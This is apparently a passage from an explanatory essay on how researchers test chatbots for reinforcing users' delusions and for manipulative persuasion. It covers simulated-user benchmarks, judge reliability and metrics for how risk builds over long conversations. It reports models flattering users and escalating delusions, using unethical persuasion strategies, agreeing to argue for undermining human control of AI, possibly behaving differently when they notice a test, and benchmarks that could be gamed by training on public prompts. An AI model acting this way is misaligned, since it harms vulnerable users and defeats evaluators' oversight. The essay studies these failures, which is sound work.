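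Consent is also difficult. If researchers tell people exactly what the chatbot will try to do, people may resist it, and the experiment no longer tests covert influence. If they say nothing, they hide their purpose, as the Unification Church's recruiters did at the bus station. Researchers usually compromise by saying that persuasion may happen and explaining the details afterwards. An explanation may not undo a belief that has built up over months, so researchers should check whether it has worked and offer more help if it has not. They should also decide in advance how far someone's ratings can move before the conversations stop, and let a person outside the team enforce that limit.

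The most promising designs try to remove an existing harmful influence. Researchers could randomly offer heavy users a less flattering version of their chatbot, a weekly call with a person, or payment for a month's break. If beliefs changed in the groups that got help but not in the others, that would be good evidence that the chatbot had been sustaining those beliefs, though it would not show how they began. Volunteers would probably already have some doubts, since the people who are surest of what the chatbot has told them have the least reason to sign up.

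## Testing models in long dialogues with simulated users

Researchers can have a second language model play a frightened person to test, without harming anyone, how much a chatbot would reinforce that person's paranoia. They give this simulated user a history, a belief and a way of talking, and hide that description from the chatbot. Software then passes messages between the two, often for ten to twenty exchanges. A third model, the judge, scores each of the chatbot's replies against a list of behaviours.

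The description of the man who suspects his brother might say that his mother died in the spring, that his brother used to pay her bills, and that the man has started to wonder where some of the money went. The simulated user writes an opening message in the man's voice, and the rest of the conversation depends on how the chatbot replies.

Developers like these tests partly because they are fast. A company can run hundreds of conversations at once, before a model has any users, and repeat them whenever it changes the model. It can also vary one thing at a time. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 30 simulated users became distressed along three paths, in one version with a delusional belief and in the other without it. Comparing the versions shows how a delusion changes a chatbot's replies to someone equally distressed, which would be very hard to learn from real users.

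### Spiral-Bench and four versions of ChatGPT

The best-known test of this kind is *Spiral-Bench* (2025), by the independent researcher Paech. Kimi K2, an open-source model, plays a trusting "seeker" who likes big ideas. The 30 opening messages include a remark about signs in everyday noise and a question about whether the chatbot feels anything when it is shut down. The tested model replies 20 times. A judge looks for four protective behaviours (pushing back, calming things down, steering towards safer ground and suggesting help) and five risky ones (escalation, sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, claiming to be conscious and giving harmful advice).

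In the first results, which The Decoder reported in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Such scores depend on how, when and for how long researchers test a model.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 14 of Paech's openings on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They tested each model both through the programming interface (API), which lets software send messages straight to a model, and through the ordinary ChatGPT website. Nearly all researchers use the API because it is easy to automate, whereas research assistants had to paste every message into the website by hand. Two assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply on eight behaviours, which did not include claims of consciousness, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per reply, based on the assistants'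 grades.

| Version tested | Risky behaviour per reply | Protective behaviour per reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.3 | 3.2 |

OpenAI provides these API versions so that people can examine the models behind ChatGPT, but ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 looked slightly worse on the website, but that difference could be due to chance, since each condition had only 14 conversations. So evaluators can't correct for the gap by assuming the API always makes a model look worse. The website may add instructions and safety filters, and OpenAI has said it may send sensitive conversations to a different model.

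On the website, the two models suggested help about equally often overall (0.81 and 0.85 per reply, weighted by strength), but at different times. ChatGPT-4o did so most around its fourth reply and then less and less. ChatGPT-5 did so little at first and more towards the end, when the simulated user was deepest in the delusion. One assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help early on, but around the seventh reply "switched and started to escalate rapidly".

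A test that stopped after five replies would also have led to different conclusions, showing a large difference between the website and the API but hardly any between the models. On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar extent in their first few replies, and they diverged sharply only in the second half of the conversation. The gap between ChatGPT-4o's website and API versions was widest at the start and had closed by about the fifteenth reply.

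The results also went out of date quickly. Paech tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues did so in early October, both with GPT-5 as the judge. In August, risky behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed. The results for ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the two dates, so the reversal probably didn't come from the simulated user or the judge. OpenAI's documentation says that the API version of ChatGPT-5 points to whichever GPT-5 model ChatGPT currently uses, so the company could replace the model without changing its name. A published score should give the date and the interface as well as the model.

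### Models told to persuade

Unlike Spiral-Bench, which leaves the tested model's behavior open, other tests instruct the model to persuade someone. PersuSafety, the framework in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, gave eight models 472 harmful tasks, such as selling a pension plan with inflated returns. GPT-4o played the target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how much the persuader used each of 15 unethical strategies.

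"Exploitative cult tactics" were among the least used strategies, but this is not very reassuring, because the conversations ended after at most 15 turns and the instructions limited each message to a sentence or two. Overwhelming someone with affection and then isolating them takes longer than that. The instructions also listed and defined all the strategies, and told the persuader to exploit what it knew of the target's weaknesses. The test therefore measured how models manipulate people when given such instructions, and it can't show how often they would do so unprompted.

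Its most useful finding was that a model that often refuses tasks can still behave badly on the ones it accepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the tasks than most models, but it used unethical strategies heavily on those it accepted.

All of these models are now old. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in February for the research organisation FAR.AI, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They told each model to persuade someone of a statement, gave it that person's opening objection, and recorded whether it tried. In August 2025, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics, such as recruiting terrorists. By February, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on such topics, but they still agreed to argue for conspiracy theories, or for undermining human control of AI, at least 80 per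 cent of the time.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade the simulated user in almost every case, including on plainly harmful topics, where its predecessor had tried only 35 per cent of the time. Rates had risen and fallen with each Gemini release over the previous year. When Kowal and colleagues set Gemini 3 to reason for longer, its rate on the harmful topics fell from about 90 to about 25 per cent. Companies can evidently train a model not to do this, but the behaviour can also return in a later release without the company noticing.

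These results concern only misuse. A model that refuses every request to recruit for a cult could still tell a lonely man each evening that nobody else understands him.

### Conversations about extremism

For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, had two human analysts play the user. Each analyst talked separately to the same ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They posed as someone curious in some conversations, and as a convinced extremist or an extremist who wanted to act in others. The researchers collected about 1,800 replies and scored each from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

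Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Among the other nine chatbots, about one reply in 30 was high-risk. The companion apps Nomi and Replika uncritically endorsed what the user said in more than 40 per cent of replies, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. But the researchers had set up the companions to be "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal" friends, which may account for part of the difference. Users could choose the same settings, so the result is still relevant, but it isn't a fair comparison of the underlying models.

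The average risk score of the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. The score could also have risen because later messages were probably more difficult to answer well. Both analysts began with the same two messages but could then write their own, and they had instructions to press harder wherever a chatbot validated a harmful idea or contradicted itself. Repeating some conversations with a fixed script would help separate the two explanations.

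Chatbots usually kept treating the user as they had at the start, whether by challenging them or going along with them. Claude was the only one that consistently calmed conversations down.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether one AI could make another more extreme. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, played 3,309 characters based on real respondents to an American survey. Another copy of the model tried to push each character towards a more extreme version of a belief over 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers gave the character a questionnaire, then deleted the questionnaire from the conversation so that it could not influence later turns.

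Characters became more extreme than those in neutral conversations, though most measures rose early and then levelled off or fell. The effect was larger when the influencer built on a belief the characters already cared about, which is similar to the worry that a chatbot does most harm by agreeing with its user. But characters also became more willing to go to war when the influencer pushed beliefs they did not care about, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Few people would react like that. The model may have picked up the heated tone of the conversation, so the study is better evidence about AI agents than about the humans they were imitating.

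### Whether simulated users behave like people

In Spiral-Bench, Kimi K2 plays the user and is instructed to be "very trusting" and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to lead the way. If it ends up claiming that it can remember the future, it is following those instructions. PersuSafety's simulated targets likewise follow instructions to be "gullible" or "resilient". These tests can therefore measure how prone a chatbot is to manipulate or flatter, but they are poor evidence of how well it would change a real person's beliefs.

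The instructions also forbid Kimi K2 to end the conversation, and tell it to restart the discussion if it stalls. Real people leave when they get bored or have somewhere else to be. A simulation of the Unification Church's workshops in which nobody could go home could not have shown how many guests left. Spiral-Bench is useful for showing how a chatbot treats the kind of person who stays, but its results don't estimate what happens to the average user.

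Results can depend heavily on which model plays the user. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) staged 480 debates about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. One side had an assigned position, and the other had none and played the person to be persuaded. On a scale from 0 to 6, GPT-6 Luna's rating hardly moved when it played this person, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's moved by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. Two evaluators who each used a different one of these models might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether chatbots can change minds.

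Often the persuader moved toward the other side's view instead. Models assigned to argue that climate change is natural started with an average rating of 2.6, where 6 means complete support for human causes, and finished at 3.9. An extra instruction to manipulate the other side had no consistent effect. The same kind of instruction did not make Gemini more persuasive with people in Google DeepMind's policy experiments. This agreement is weak evidence that simulated users respond as people do, because an instruction can hardly improve persuasion if the target barely changes its view, as was the case with Luna. Google DeepMind also saw more manipulative cues when Gemini talked to synthetic users, so the choice of user may affect a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its apparent efficacy.

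A simulated user's beliefs during a conversation are unclear. In the climate debates, models accepted nearly nine in ten of each other's arguments. Siahkamari and colleagues used these acceptances and rejections to calculate each model's position as the debate went on, but this matched the model's separate rating only about a third of the time. To track a simulated user's beliefs, researchers should ask for a rating outside the conversation, as Seckin and colleagues did, rather than infer them from how agreeable the user sounds.

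Some developers try to choose realistic simulated users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose Claude Sonnet 5 after five experts rated conversations by six candidate models without knowing which was which. This is sensible, but a simulated user can sound human without changing its mind as a human would. Simulated users also tend to lose track of their goals in long conversations, according to *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out tasks. It cites evidence that these agents do worse when the simulated user is more realistic. If the same is true of conversations about beliefs, crude simulations could make chatbots look safer than they are.

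Researchers can avoid inventing a user by replaying real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. Each excerpt ended with a message from the person, and the researchers scored newer models' replies to it. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86 per cent of the replies that the researchers scored for it. GPT-5.4 did so in 16 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64 per cent.

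These figures probably exaggerate the improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it scored only 50 per cent when the researchers ran it again. They had picked the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would usually look better. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, so Moore and colleagues warn that the test may understate how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

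Replaying real conversations allows much longer histories than most simulations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30 to 41 per cent. But the real person's next message was a response to the old chatbot, so replay can't show whether a better answer from a newer model would have changed the conversation. Simulated users can react to a better answer, though perhaps not as the real person would have. It makes sense to use both methods and to be cautious where they disagree.

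### Whether the judge is right

Kirgis and colleagues' two research assistants agreed only moderately about the strength of each behaviour, with a correlation of 0.41. Each agreed better with GPT-5, at about 0.5. A consistent grader will often agree with two erratic ones more than they agree with each other, so GPT-5 was not necessarily the best judge of the three. If the assistants' errors were independent and about equally large, even a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41).

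Agreement also depended on the behaviour being graded. The assistants' grades correlated at 0.68 for suggesting help, which is easy to spot, but at only 0.09, close to chance, for harmful advice. The main comparisons between versions of ChatGPT came out the same whoever did the grading, so totals can be reliable even when some individual labels are wrong. A claim about harmful advice alone would need better grading.

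A judge's reported accuracy depends on how people check its scores. In PersuSafety, people confirmed 92.6 per cent of the judge's scores, but they saw each score before deciding whether it was right, which makes it easy to agree with it. For *DelusionEval*, the judge had matched people's labels 78 per cent of the time.

Simulated conversations can also be too simple to test a judge well. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), Claude read 30 invented conversations and voted five times after each message on whether they showed unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. When a warning required all five votes, Claude identified all ten conversations that showed such attachment and raised no false alarms. When three votes were enough, it also flagged six of the ten that were merely sycophantic. Claude had written the conversations itself, so real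 ones would probably be harder to classify.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model might behave better if it suspects that it is being tested, and a simulated user's odd habits might give the test away. Kimi K2, playing the user, writes only in lower case, never says goodbye and sometimes describes implausible situations. In one conversation, it kept typing to ChatGPT-5 while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital. ChatGPT-5 responded warmly and did not question any of this. The transcript doesn't show whether it was fooled or playing along.

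Mentioning a study may also make a model behave worse. Kowal and colleagues' standard instructions said that the conversation was part of research on persuasion and told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". When they removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on the harmful topics 75 per cent of the time, down from nearly always. Either sentence could be responsible for the difference.

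Evaluators could mix simulated conversations with real ones that people have agreed to share, and ask the tested model which are which. If it can easily tell them apart, evaluators should put less trust in its good behaviour in the simulations. They should also keep some opening messages secret. Spiral-Bench's opening messages are public, so a company could train a model on them and raise the model's score without improving how it treats real users.

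### Scoring the path

Morrin argues that researchers should score the whole course of a conversation, including when risk first appears, how it builds, and whether the chatbot repairs a mistake when challenged. He borrows this approach from psychotherapy research, which distinguishes relationships that strengthen early from those that break down and recover.

Suppose a simulated user plays the man who suspects his brother, and two models each reply eight times. A judge scores how strongly each reply reinforces his suspicion, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly).

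Model A begins badly, replying that the missing money sounds like theft and then that the user should trust his instincts. Before the fifth reply, the user mentions that his aunt says the money paid for his mother's carers. Model A replies that it judged too quickly and suggests asking to see the invoices. From then on, it encourages him to talk to his brother.

Model B begins by listing innocent explanations. In its fourth reply it agrees that the brother's silence is odd. When the man mentions the carers, it suggests that his aunt may be covering for his brother, and later it tells him that his brother has fooled the whole family.

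| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The totals are equal, but most people would rather their father talked to Model A. Model B would have scored better in a test that stopped after four replies, with 1 point to Model A's 9.

Three further measures describe the difference:

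- **Slope.** This works as it does for people's weekly ratings, with replies in place of weeks. With eight replies, it equals the sum of each score multiplied by (reply number − 4.5), divided by 42. This gives 18 ÷ 42, or about +0.43, for Model B and −0.43 for Model A.
- **First escalation.** If a score of 2 or more counts as escalation, Model A escalates in its first reply and Model B in its fifth.
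- **Recovery after a challenge.** Model A's score falls from 2 just before the man mentions the carers to 0 two replies later. Model B's score rises from 1 to 2 over the same replies and never comes back down.

The three measures can rank models differently. Model B behaves well for longer, so it does better on first escalation, but it does worse on the other two. Researchers should therefore report all three and show the scores themselves.

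Researchers should run each scenario many times and average the paths, since the same two models may talk quite differently each time. Some conversations will never reach the threshold for escalation, and leaving them out would make escalation look faster than it is. If a conversation ends after 20 replies without escalating, researchers should record its time to escalation as at least 20 replies, just as medical researchers count a patient who is still alive when a study ends as having survived at least that long.

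For a fair measure of recovery, the simulated user should raise the same challenge at the same point with every model, and some runs should omit the challenge. Without those runs for comparison, regression to the mean could be mistaken for recovery.

Companies have begun to publish some results from these tests. According to Morrin, OpenAI reported results in October 2025 from a 40-turn test about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5's August version gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed fairly steady. Two months later, Anthropic published results from a similar test, apparently of 15 turns. It gave only overall rates, which would not have shown such a decline.

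Even a 40-turn conversation fits into one evening. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept each conversation separate, so they could not test how its memory affects later conversations. An evaluator could instead leave the memory on and have the same simulated user return every day for a month, always starting with the same neutral message. If the chatbot's first reply treated the brother's guilt as settled on day 30 but not on day 1, the suspicion would have carried over between conversations.
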